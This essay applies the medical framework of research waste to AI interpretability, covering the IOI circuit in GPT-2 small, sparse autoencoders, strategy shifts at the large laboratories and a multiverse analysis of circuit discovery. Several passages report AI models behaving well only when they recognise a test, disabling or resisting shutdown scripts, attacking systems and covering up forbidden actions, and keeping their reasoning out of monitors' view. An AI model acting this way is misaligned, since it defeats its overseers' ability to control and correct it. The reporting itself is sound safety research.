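# Research waste in AI interpretability and how to measure and reduce it

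## Research waste and interpretability research

Research waste is work that yields nothing usable because of problems that reasonable effort could have prevented. The idea comes from medicine, where Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou argued in 2009 that most spending on health research is wasted in this way. Chalmers helped establish the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, and Glasziou is a general practitioner and professor of evidence-based medicine. Their argument belongs to metascience, the empirical study of how researchers do, report and check their work.

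Interpretability research aims to explain how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Most of the evidence about waste in this field concerns mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. No one has measured how much of this work is waste. Medical researchers have a way of breaking the question into parts that can be applied here, and a well-known estimate of waste that needs to be interpreted carefully.

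### Four places to lose a study

*Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence* (Chalmers and Glasziou, 2009) divides a study into four stages: the choice of question, the design, publication, and the report itself.

Research on osteoarthritis of the knee, for example, did not match patients' priorities. Patients and their clinicians wanted more rigorous trials of physiotherapy and surgery, and some assessment of education and coping strategies. Only 9% of the patients wanted more research on drugs, yet over 80% of the randomised trials tested drugs.

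Waste in design covers both studies that nobody needed and studies that could not answer their own question. In a sample of 234 trials from the major general medical journals, 18% did not adequately conceal which treatment the next patient would get, and another 26% did not make clear whether they had. A doctor who can guess the next allocation can steer sicker patients away from one treatment, which makes the comparison unreliable.

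A review of studies first presented as conference abstracts estimated that only 53% had been published in full nine years later. Studies with disappointing results were more likely to go unpublished. Among published trials, only about 60% describe the treatment well enough for a clinician to use it. Checking references and contacting authors can raise that share to 90%, so for many trials the missing details existed but were left out of the published report.

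Chalmers and Glasziou wrote that some research waste is "inevitable and bearable", but it is hard to say which waste that is. *Avoidable waste of research related to outcome planning and reporting*, a 2018 study of clinical trials, offers a workable test. The study looked for trials that lacked a result important to patients, then asked five experts whether the researchers could have measured it. The loss counted as avoidable only if measuring the result would have been easy and would have cost nothing extra.

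### The 85% figure

The famous 85% figure comes from combining the losses at three of the stages. If half of 100 projects have avoidable design flaws, 50 remain. If half of those are never published in full, 25 remain, and if half of the published reports are unusable, 12.5 remain. The other 87.5% of the effort is wasted, which Chalmers and Glasziou rounded down to 85%.

In general form:

usable share = d × p × r

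Here d is the share of studies with no serious avoidable design flaw, p is the share of those studies that are published, and r is the share of the published ones that have a usable report. A reform that raises any one of these rates from a half to one doubles the output.

The formula is exact when written this way, because each rate applies only to what survived the previous step. But nobody had such rates. Chalmers and Glasziou took their three 50% figures from different samples of trials, and multiplying such figures is legitimate only if the losses are independent. They addressed this objection in a footnote to their 2016 defence of the estimate, *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*. The reporting figures came only from published studies, so the calculation already accounted for the link between publication and reporting. They did assume that design flaws and publication were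 independent, though they thought the true correlation was modest.

Their own rates also limit how much correlation can reduce the waste. If only 25 projects in 100 are both published and usably reported, at most 25 can be usable, even if all 25 have a sound design, so correlation alone cannot bring the waste below 75%.

One can check the multiplication by scoring the same trials at every stage. Chapman, Aldaffaa and colleagues (2019) did this for 304 registered trials in *Research waste in surgical randomized controlled trials*, and Lu, Xu and colleagues (2021) used the same method for 137 trials in *Characteristics and Research Waste Among Randomized Clinical Trials in Gastric Cancer*. Multiplying the stage rates from their counts gives a predicted share of trials with no defect, which can be compared with the actual share.

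| | Published | Adequately reported | No design flaw | Predicted free of waste | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman and colleagues | 221 of 304 | 97 of 219 | 60 of 219 | 8.8% | 45 of 304 (14.8%) |
| Lu and colleagues | 81 of 137 | 65 of 81 | 18 of 81 | 10.5% | 18 of 137 (13.1%) |

In both samples, more trials avoided every problem than would be expected if the problems were independent. The surgical counts show a correlation between design and reporting. Of the 60 published trials with a sound design, 45 (75%) were also adequately reported, compared with 52 of the 159 with a flawed design (33%). The 2016 footnote does not discuss this correlation, which is partly an artefact of the scoring. Both teams counted an "unclear" risk of bias as a design flaw, so a sound trial with a vague methods section fails on both design and reporting. Chapman and colleagues also set their pass mark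 for reporting at the median score, which almost guaranteed that about half the trials would fail.

The similarity between the surgical study's total of 85% waste and the gastric cancer study's 87% is therefore less impressive than it looks. The stage rates behind those totals differ widely (44% of the surgical reports were adequate, compared with 80% of the gastric ones), and both studies count a trial as waste if it has a single defect. *Profiles of research waste in randomized clinical trials*, a 2026 study of breast cancer treatment, uses the same rule and counts every unpublished trial as wasted by default. Waste estimates also depend on the tool used to judge trial quality. A 2024 scoping review, *Several methods for assessing research waste in reviews with a systematic search*, lists at least four tools that earlier reviewers had used to judge randomised trials.

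A yes-or-no rule also ignores severity, so a forged trial and a trial with one unclear item count equally toward the 85% figure. In *90% of scientific research is crap*, the statistician Adrian Barnett (2025) sorts bad research into three layers: fraud at the bottom, avoidable errors in the middle, and at the top, studies that went wrong but taught the researchers something. He argues that the top layer still has value.

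The publication rate has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Zombie statistics on half of all clinical trials unpublished* (2015), a blog post, argued that the 50% figure described the last century, and that disclosure of recent trials is nearer 80–90% when results posted in online registries are counted. Glasziou and Chalmers responded to such doubts in The BMJ (2017), citing a study of 4,347 trials, of which 57% had reached a journal and 67% had made results public somewhere. They said the waste is serious whether the missing share is 30%, 40% or 50%. The formula partly supports their view, since the usable share rises only to 22.5% if the publication rate is 90% and the other two rates stay at a half.

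Other omissions have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. The sum leaves out the choice of research question because Glasziou and Chalmers saw no justifiable way to quantify it. A perfectly executed trial therefore passes all three tests even if its question doesn't matter to any patient. The sum also leaves out inefficient regulation and management, as Macleod (2014) notes in The Lancet.

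Finally, some of the loss is reversible. Researchers can still publish an old trial or complete a thin report, though they can't redesign a finished study. Glasziou and Chalmers's suggestion that such salvage might recover up to 75% of the waste looks too generous. At their own rates, 75 of every 100 projects are unpublished or badly reported, but half of those also have design flaws, so perfect salvage would raise the usable share only from 12.5% to 50%. Delay makes salvage harder, because research data disappear at perhaps 7% a year, according to an estimate they cite.

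The medical evidence supports the claim that most trials have at least one avoidable defect, but it does not show that 85% of the funding produced nothing of value.

Researchers in other fields have still adopted the framework. Applied linguists have used its stages as a checklist for their own discipline. *Research waste in ecology*, from the Dutch ecology institute NIOO-KNAW, reports that 67% of research is lost at the design stage, 45% of studies are never published as papers, and up to 41% of published studies do not report their results in full. Multiplying the remaining shares leaves about 11% of research usable. This matches the worse end of the range in *Supporting study registration to reduce research waste* (Purgar, Glasziou and colleagues, 2024), which puts the share of ecological research with limited or no value at 82–89%.

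### One sentence inside GPT-2

Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but they do not design the mechanisms it learns and mostly do not know what they are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or to reach another practical goal, such as spotting dangerous reasoning or editing what the model does. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a model solves a whole class of problems, while other branches of interpretability explain single decisions or build models that are simple enough to understand from the start.

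The standard example in interpretability research is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". An English speaker would continue with "Mary", and GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, usually does too. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. An attention head carries information from some of the earlier tokens to the current position. Other blocks, called MLPs, process each position separately.

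In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find which attention heads the model uses to choose the right name. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

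The main tool was path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input, to see whether the output changes. Here, the model runs on the Mary and John sentence, but one head is given the activity it had on the same sentence with three unrelated names. If Mary's lead collapses, that head was carrying something the task needs. Path patching sends the substituted activity along chosen routes only, which separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

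Working backward from the output, Wang and colleagues found a few late heads, which they called name movers, that attend to Mary and copy the name into the answer. They then found four earlier heads that steer the name movers away from John, and still earlier heads that detect that John has occurred twice. Together, the heads follow a procedure that a person could also follow, which is to find the names, drop the one that repeats, and say the one that remains.

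The result is a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Earlier researchers had mostly probed or patched parts of a model. Bau Lab's teaching page *Circuit Discovery* dates the move to whole circuits to 2022 and gives the IOI paper as one example.

Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed circuit or explanation reproduces the full model's behaviour. They ran the circuit alone by replacing the activity of every other head with an average taken over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit's lead differed from the full model's by 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.

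Faithfulness is a weak test by itself. A cruder circuit, without several of the heads that the team thought important, came within 0.1 of the full model. The team therefore added two more criteria. Minimality requires that every head in the circuit matter, and each did, if only slightly. Completeness requires that the circuit and the model still agree after the same heads are removed from both. The two agreed when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, but when the team searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The team reported this failure and also said that they did not understand what the MLPs contribute.

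Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict when the model would fail. If GPT-2 small relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added "Mary had a good day" to the story, the model preferred John 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. This is a real prediction from a mechanism, though they concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

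A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activity. In the same example, one could train a probe on the activity at the end of the sentence to tell whether the first or the second name is the repeated one. Success would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because a probe detects only correlation. Researchers therefore follow up with patching.

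Another difficulty is that a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. To address this, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network, is trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature means one thing. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse features to GPT-2 small on IOI. It reports the model's accuracy as 79.7%, which gives a rather different impression of the model than 99.3% does. The figures presumably differ because the paper scores the exact next word, not merely which of two names the model rates as more likely.

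The example is now so well known that language models can recite it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic when most of the team was at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore only be recalling published work.

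### Running it again and testing it again

Researchers can check a result like the 87% by reproducing or replicating it. A reproduction reruns the original code on the original data to see whether it gives the reported numbers. Redwood released its code, so anyone can try this. A replication tests the same claim with a new implementation, new data or a new model, such as patching code written from scratch or sentences that fit none of the 15 templates. Rerunning the original code repeats any bugs in it, so a reproduction can match the reported numbers even if a bug made them wrong.

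Wang and colleagues took a first step towards replication with the larger GPT-2 medium. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. Later experiments would need to test how much the circuit in GPT-2 small changes with the analyst's settings.

Reading a replication as a simple pass or fail can also mislead. In *Ill informed replications will increase our avoidable waste of research*, Glasziou and Chalmers describe trials of corticosteroids for women in premature labour. The first trial found a clear fall in early deaths among the babies. Only two of the seven later trials found a statistically significant fall, but most of the trials were too small, and pooling all eight strengthened the original finding. Glasziou and Chalmers also warn that an exact repeat of a flawed method will at best confirm a biased result, a problem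 that extends well beyond medicine.

### What waste would look like here

An interpretability study would be wasteful in its choice of question if it carefully explained a behaviour that no user needs explained, or that existing work already explains well enough. The users are other researchers and the people who build, monitor and audit AI systems. Whether the work on IOI avoids this waste is debatable. No one needs to know how GPT-2 small picks a name, but Wang and colleagues defend the choice by analogy with model organisms in biology, where studying one species helps researchers understand others. That defence depends on what later researchers managed to do with the methods.

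A design would be wasteful if its result could not have counted against the hypothesis. The usual safeguard is a null model, such as a network with random weights, in which a sound method should find nothing. The cruder circuit in the IOI paper served a similar purpose, because without it the 87% result would have looked like stronger evidence than it is.

Waste from unpublished studies is the hardest kind to detect. Medical researchers can estimate it because ethics committees and trial registers list studies that began. An experiment on a downloaded model needs no approval, so a failed attempt to identify a circuit may go unrecorded, and another team may spend months repeating it.

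Finally, a report would be unusable if it gave a faithfulness score but omitted the prompts, the replacement for the removed heads, and the measure of success, all of which affect the score.

A failed experiment is not necessarily waste. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, they expected the behaviour to break, but the model's lead for the correct name fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had been idle or doing something else, had taken over the copying. The experiment was worthwhile because the question was a good one, no easier check would have answered it, and the result changed their picture of the model. They named these heads backup name movers and reported them in the paper. If they hadn't, the next group to try the same knockout would have had to find them again.

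## Citation data, surveys and team accounts on the choice of questions

Chalmers and Glasziou could compare research on knee osteoarthritis with what patients had said they wanted, and show that the two did not match. Interpretability has several kinds of user and no agreed list of what they need, so the evidence on its choice of questions is indirect. It comes from citation counts, an opinion survey, lists of training projects, and the accounts of teams that changed direction.

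### Influence on language research

Interpretability is often criticized for giving the people who build language models little they can use. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined that criticism for natural language processing (NLP). They collected every paper from ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. Between March and June 2024, they also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

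Their category, "interpretability and analysis", is much wider than mechanistic interpretability. It covers any paper that aims to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work internally. For papers from outside the two conferences, a classifier predicted the topic from the title and abstract. It was 78% and 88% accurate on two sets of papers with known topics.

A few famous papers can dominate a citation average, so Mosbach and colleagues instead measured how often a random interpretability paper had more citations than a random paper on another topic from the same year. Among 2023 papers, interpretability papers had more citations than machine translation papers in 57.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean parity. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability papers that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside interpretability,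 but other topics also get most of their citations from outside their own topic.

The survey answers were also favourable. Of the 138 respondents, 133 called the work important, and 60% of those outside interpretability said it had given them research ideas. Most thought progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Respondents saw the least use for it in engineering large language models, where 31% called it unimportant. Those who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its contribution to progress lower than the others did, possibly because they know the field better or because the others read only its best papers.

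Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers on other topics that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third of them proposed a new method. This shows that interpretability research sometimes helps people build things, but not how often, because the sample contained only papers it had already heavily influenced. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work.

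One respondent pointed out that the survey asked whether interpretability was useful, not whether it was the best use of limited time and money. Of the criticisms of the survey, this one matters most for research waste, because a question can be popular, well cited and mildly useful while a better one goes unstudied. Citations don't show whether a better question was available either, and most citations to the influential interpretability papers only supplied background. Some respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," rejected usefulness as a standard altogether.

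The study also provides little evidence about work on circuits or SAEs, because it left out the main machine learning conferences and the forums and company blogs where much mechanistic work appears. PhD students made up 41% of the respondents, and only one respondent was a practitioner who did no research, so the survey hardly reached the people who would use the findings in products.

The survey also recorded what NLP researchers found lacking in mid-2024. In a quarter of the answers, respondents complained that the field had no big picture or unified understanding. The next most frequent complaints were that the work was not useful in practice and did not improve models. The first complaint is a reason to seek deeper theory, while the other two are reasons to seek quicker results. The large laboratories were soon arguing over which of these to pursue.

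### Fellowship projects

Later counts cover people and projects rather than influence. In his introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), collected the projects and mentor streams publicly listed by four fellowships that train AI safety researchers: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labelled each by research theme, including mechanistic interpretability, and treats each project as a bet by the senior researcher who offers it. The resulting count measures what mentors want to supervise, not who needs the answers or whether the projects succeed.

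The share of projects that count as mechanistic interpretability also depends on how projects with several labels are counted. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, and a project can have more than one label. A Berkeley project on detecting the internal signs of deception is listed under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so it could count as one interpretability project or as a third of one. The label also covers both full reverse engineering and simple detectors, so the share could stay the same even if the questions changed completely.

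At least one programme, MATS, has judged its own research mix to be lopsided, saying in its retrospective on the winter of 2023–24 that it would move its portfolio away from "such a large interpretability dominance". Corrections like this may come late. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely align, and that one tends to lag the other by years.

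### Google DeepMind's change of course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and seven colleagues, announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer neural networks. The team now starts from obstacles to a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models whose results should track the real goal. For example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it.

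Disappointment was one reason, and the team lists several obstacles to full reverse engineering. SAEs reproduce a model's activity with errors that show no sign of going away. Models now work through long chains of steps and tool calls, which are harder to trace than a single prediction. Networks can also compensate for damage, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small, so the results of disabling a component are hard to interpret.

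The other reason was that recent models do things worth explaining. The team's main example is a behaviour that researchers had barely seen before 2025. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to obtain a steering vector, a direction in that activity that corresponds to recognising a test. When they subtracted the vector, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. Google DeepMind notes that the vector might carry some misalignment of its own and so have produced the behaviour it seemed to uncover, but does not believe this happened.

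The team resolved its second example without needing to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they wrote in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clearer prompt.

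The post advises against exploring in tiny models such as GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not carry over to current systems. It allows exceptions for projects with a convincing link to a real goal. By that standard, the question behind the IOI circuit would need a stronger justification than the analogy with model organisms in biology.

Nanda and colleagues chose examples in which simple methods worked, and they say that the real reasons for their view come from many other projects. The examples show that partial understanding can be enough, but they don't rule out that deeper understanding would have been worth the effort. In advising other researchers, the team also assumes that too many of them do undirected work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that it is "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

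### The case for ambitious reverse engineering

The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, revisits the original rationale for reverse engineering language models. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. If it worked, it could explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built. Anticipating problems is hard with proxy tasks, because someone has to suspect a problem before designing a test for it.

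A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that major scientific advances often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would do for the world, the commenter wrote, and planning for a payoff within ten years would have steered them elsewhere. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected work might produce the most important insights, but they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They still expect the field to do too much of it, because researchers enjoy it.

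The dispute becomes sharper over time limits. The DeepMind team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working. Suppose that an idea has a probability q of leading nowhere, that a check takes c months and catches every dead end, and that dropping a dead end saves s months. The check will also kill some good ideas. Let f be the chance that it kills a good one, and V the value of a success, measured in months of the team's work. The check is worth making if

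q × s > c + (1 − q) × f × V

If a project has even odds of failing and a half-month check would save six months of work when it fails, the check saves an expected three months. The expected loss from checking is 0.5 + 0.5 × f × V months, where f is the chance that the check wrongly ends a good idea and V is the value of a success in months of work. The check is therefore worthwhile while f × V is below 5. If it wrongly ends one good idea in ten, it is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than 50 months of work. Someone who expects a theory on the scale of Darwin's will put V far above 50, while someone who expects useful tools will put it lower. The team lets researchers extend a project that shows promise, which reduces f, but no one has measured f or V.

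*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to scoring interpretability work on proxy tasks. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, and the results then have to compete with methods that skip that effort, so the work that survives is whatever scores best, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a real risk, but DeepMind's definition of a proxy task is broad enough to reduce it, since a proxy task can be a prediction that follows from an explanation and could turn out false. Wang and colleagues' prediction that GPT-2 small would do worse when both names were repeated would qualify. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet 4.5 work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a finding at the end but not very helpful while looking for one.

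### Goodfire's claim about neurons

In autumn 2026 the interpretability start-up Goodfire gave the ambitious side new evidence, arguing that the individual neurons of language models are already largely readable. Researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed hard to read, so the claim bears on whether SAEs were the right problem to work on.

testingthewaters summarises three arguments. First, few neurons matter at any moment. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many sub-networks, Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Second, Goodfire sorted each neuron's firings by the context in which they occur and the reason for them, and most neurons had only one such grouping. Third, automatically written descriptions of neurons predicted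 how they behave.

The first argument is the weakest, because a neuron can fire rarely and still mean several things. The other two address meaning directly, but they depend on the texts that Goodfire used. An explanation that works on ordinary documents may fail on the unusual inputs that matter for safety. The blogger testingthewaters proposes trying the method on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), gibberish, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The blogger also suggests that, at minimum, the explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

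Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside tests of the result, but not to dismiss it.

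If the claim holds up, full reverse engineering is less hopeless than DeepMind judged in 2025, and much of the effort on SAEs went into a smaller problem than researchers believed. That would not mean they should have known, because Goodfire's pruning result comes from a mixture-of-experts model, while much of the early work used small models of an older design, whose neurons may have been harder to read.

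### Anthropic's new priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

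The two laboratories did not reach their conclusions independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. DeepMind's leading example came from Lindsey's team, and Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind post.

Their reasons also differ. DeepMind recommended starting with the easiest methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey worries that this method is losing its value. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Catching misbehaviour in such models will increasingly require inspecting their internal activity. Lindsey adds that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model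 was "thinking" when it acted.

The Jacobian lens, one of the team's newer tools, is an example of this work. It reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers by averaging how small changes there affect the output. Some positions in the text add mostly noise to that average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activity, fit a separate estimate to each group, and learn to discard the groups that give poor readouts. In their tests, the new version, which does not require a complete account of the network, revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

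### Were sparse autoencoders a reasonable bet?

Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now says it made "significant tactical errors". The team had hoped SAEs would make any internal activity readable. It measured progress by how closely an SAE could reproduce the original activity while using few features. Those scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make an SAE useful. The team says that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that set off much of this work, it learned little about whether SAEs could make any internal activity readable.

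The team learned more when it tested SAEs on specific tasks. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data. This proved mostly false, as did similar hopes in other experiments where simpler methods did better. The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but not good enough to justify the amount of work the field had put into them.

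Whether this was waste depends on what researchers could have known at the time. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that the usual scores hid a serious problem. If one replaced a model's activity at a single layer with the best available SAE's version of it, the model usually became as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers obscured this by reporting the share of the loss that the SAE recovered:

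share recovered = (loss with the layer deleted − loss with the SAE) / (loss with the layer deleted − normal loss)

Deleting a layer's activity damages a model so much that almost anything looks good by comparison. In an invented example, the normal loss is 3, deletion raises it to 12, and the SAE gives 3.4. The share recovered is 8.6/9, or 96%, even though a rise of 0.4 makes a language model much worse. The same caution applies to the 2.9% in Goodfire's pruning test.

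Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, agreed in a reply that this way of scoring gives misleadingly large numbers. Nanda replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality", but guessed that SAEs could still be useful. So Nanda, a leader of the DeepMind work, already doubted the measure by about the time the team was optimising something close to it. Testing SAEs against ordinary probes required no new theory or unusual data.

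The initial decision to work on SAEs looks reasonable. The problem appeared real, success would have helped almost every part of the field, and researchers could not have settled by argument alone whether the method would work. Some of the later effort looks avoidable, because researchers spent months improving reconstruction scores before asking whether better scores made SAEs more useful. Nobody has measured how much time this took, at DeepMind or across the field.

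SAEs have also produced lasting results. Researchers have used them to show that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing, and to help extract a hidden goal from a model. Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026) still called them a valuable tool. If models' written reasoning keeps getting less informative, tools that read their internal activity may be more useful in a few years than they seemed in 2025.

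The critics' foresight is difficult to judge. One commenter under the DeepMind post called the outcome "entirely foreseeable", and had taken that position in advance by leaving interpretability out of an earlier agenda for machine learning safety. But a field always has sceptics, and some of them will be right about any project that disappoints. A fair test would include all of a critic's forecasts, even warnings about methods that later succeeded.

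Hindsight also affects the teams' own accounts. Nanda and colleagues already knew how the SAE work had turned out when they decided which choices had been mistakes, and they were also recommending a new approach. They had no comparison group of similar researchers who spent 2024 on proxy tasks. Some of the best tasks did not yet exist, since models had only begun to show behaviour such as recognising tests. The team says it would "certainly have predicted" in 2024 that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from such behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 result went against that prediction, but the team was recalling its views a year later. A forecast dated at the time would have been stronger evidence of what the team believed when it chose to work on SAEs.

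## Experiments that vary the analyst's choices

A study with a good question can still be wasted if its answer depends on settings that another competent researcher would have chosen differently. Wang and colleagues made many such choices when they looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. For example, they replaced the activity of removed heads with an average, but they could have used zeros or the activity from one other sentence.

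Psychologists had already encountered this problem. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued that researchers who try several analyses and report only one can present almost anything as statistically significant. If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, ten independent analyses have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%.

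In 2016, Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which a researcher repeats an analysis under every defensible combination of settings (each called a specification) and reports how much the conclusion changes. In 2020, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson added the specification curve, a graph that shows each result with the choices that produced it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied these methods to the IOI task in GPT-2 small.

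### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

Mahale's question comes from auditing. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documents that describe each system's general logic. If a company filed a circuit as part of that description, a second analyst with the same model and software should reach a compatible account.

Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

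| Choice | What it decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | The output measure used to rank connections | 7 |
| Ablation | What replaces the activity of a removed connection | 7 |
| Corruption | Which altered sentences supply the replacement | 4 |
| Evaluation metric | How to score the finished circuit | 4 |
| Threshold | How good the score must be, which sets the circuit's size | 3 |
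| Prompt variant | Which version of the prompts to use | 2 |
| Seed | Which prompts enter the sample | 5 |

Only five of the seven ablations use altered sentences, so ablation and corruption together give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. Multiplying by the other choices gives 18,480 specifications. One discovery objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840.

Mahale preregistered the study by recording the plan and decision rules in a dated public file before the main run. The file also included two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

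For 8,279 specifications (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold. Fixed code turned each of the other 7,561 circuits into a short statement about whether early, middle or late layers dominate and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The counts were:

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 477 | 36 | 3,107 |
| Middle layers | 269 | 283 | 90 |
| Late layers | 2,153 | 657 | 489 |

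The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here n is the number of specifications that led to a given statement, N is the total number of specifications, and the sum runs over all nine statements. Counting each pair in both orders, the most common statement contributes 3,107 × 3,106 = 9,650,342 matching pairs, and all nine statements together contribute 15,341,442. The total number of pairs is 7,561 × 7,560 = 57,161,160, so 26.8% of pairs match and the flip rate is 73.2%. The maximum possible flip rate with nine statements is 88.9%.

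Mahale decided in advance that a circuit should be filed only if at least 80% of specifications produced the same statement. The most common statement came from 41.1% of them. The two most common statements also placed the behaviour at opposite ends of the model.

The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, measured as the number of edges (connections between components) they shared divided by the number of distinct edges across the two.

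### How much comes from circuit size

The 4% figure is low partly because the circuits range in size from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of only 0.1% with it. Mahale's counts for each size imply that 47% of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, even if the smaller circuit had been entirely inside the larger.

Size also explains much of the disagreement between early and late layers. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same statement, which must be "early layers, distributed" because no other distributed class is large enough to include them all. These circuits account for 2,692 of the 3,107 cases. Mahale says the early and late statements contradict each other, but they could also come from cutting one ranked list of edges at two different points, since Wang and colleagues' circuit has important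 heads in both early and late layers.

Mahale therefore removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance. The published rates for each size, which keep the size label in the statement, imply a flip rate of about 45% between equal-sized circuits with up to 2,000 edges and 0% between larger ones.

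Circuits built from randomly chosen edges were less stable than the discovered circuits. At equal size, and with the size label kept for both, the random circuits disagreed in 42.3% of pairs and the discovered circuits in 27.5%. The discovered circuits therefore carry some information about the model.

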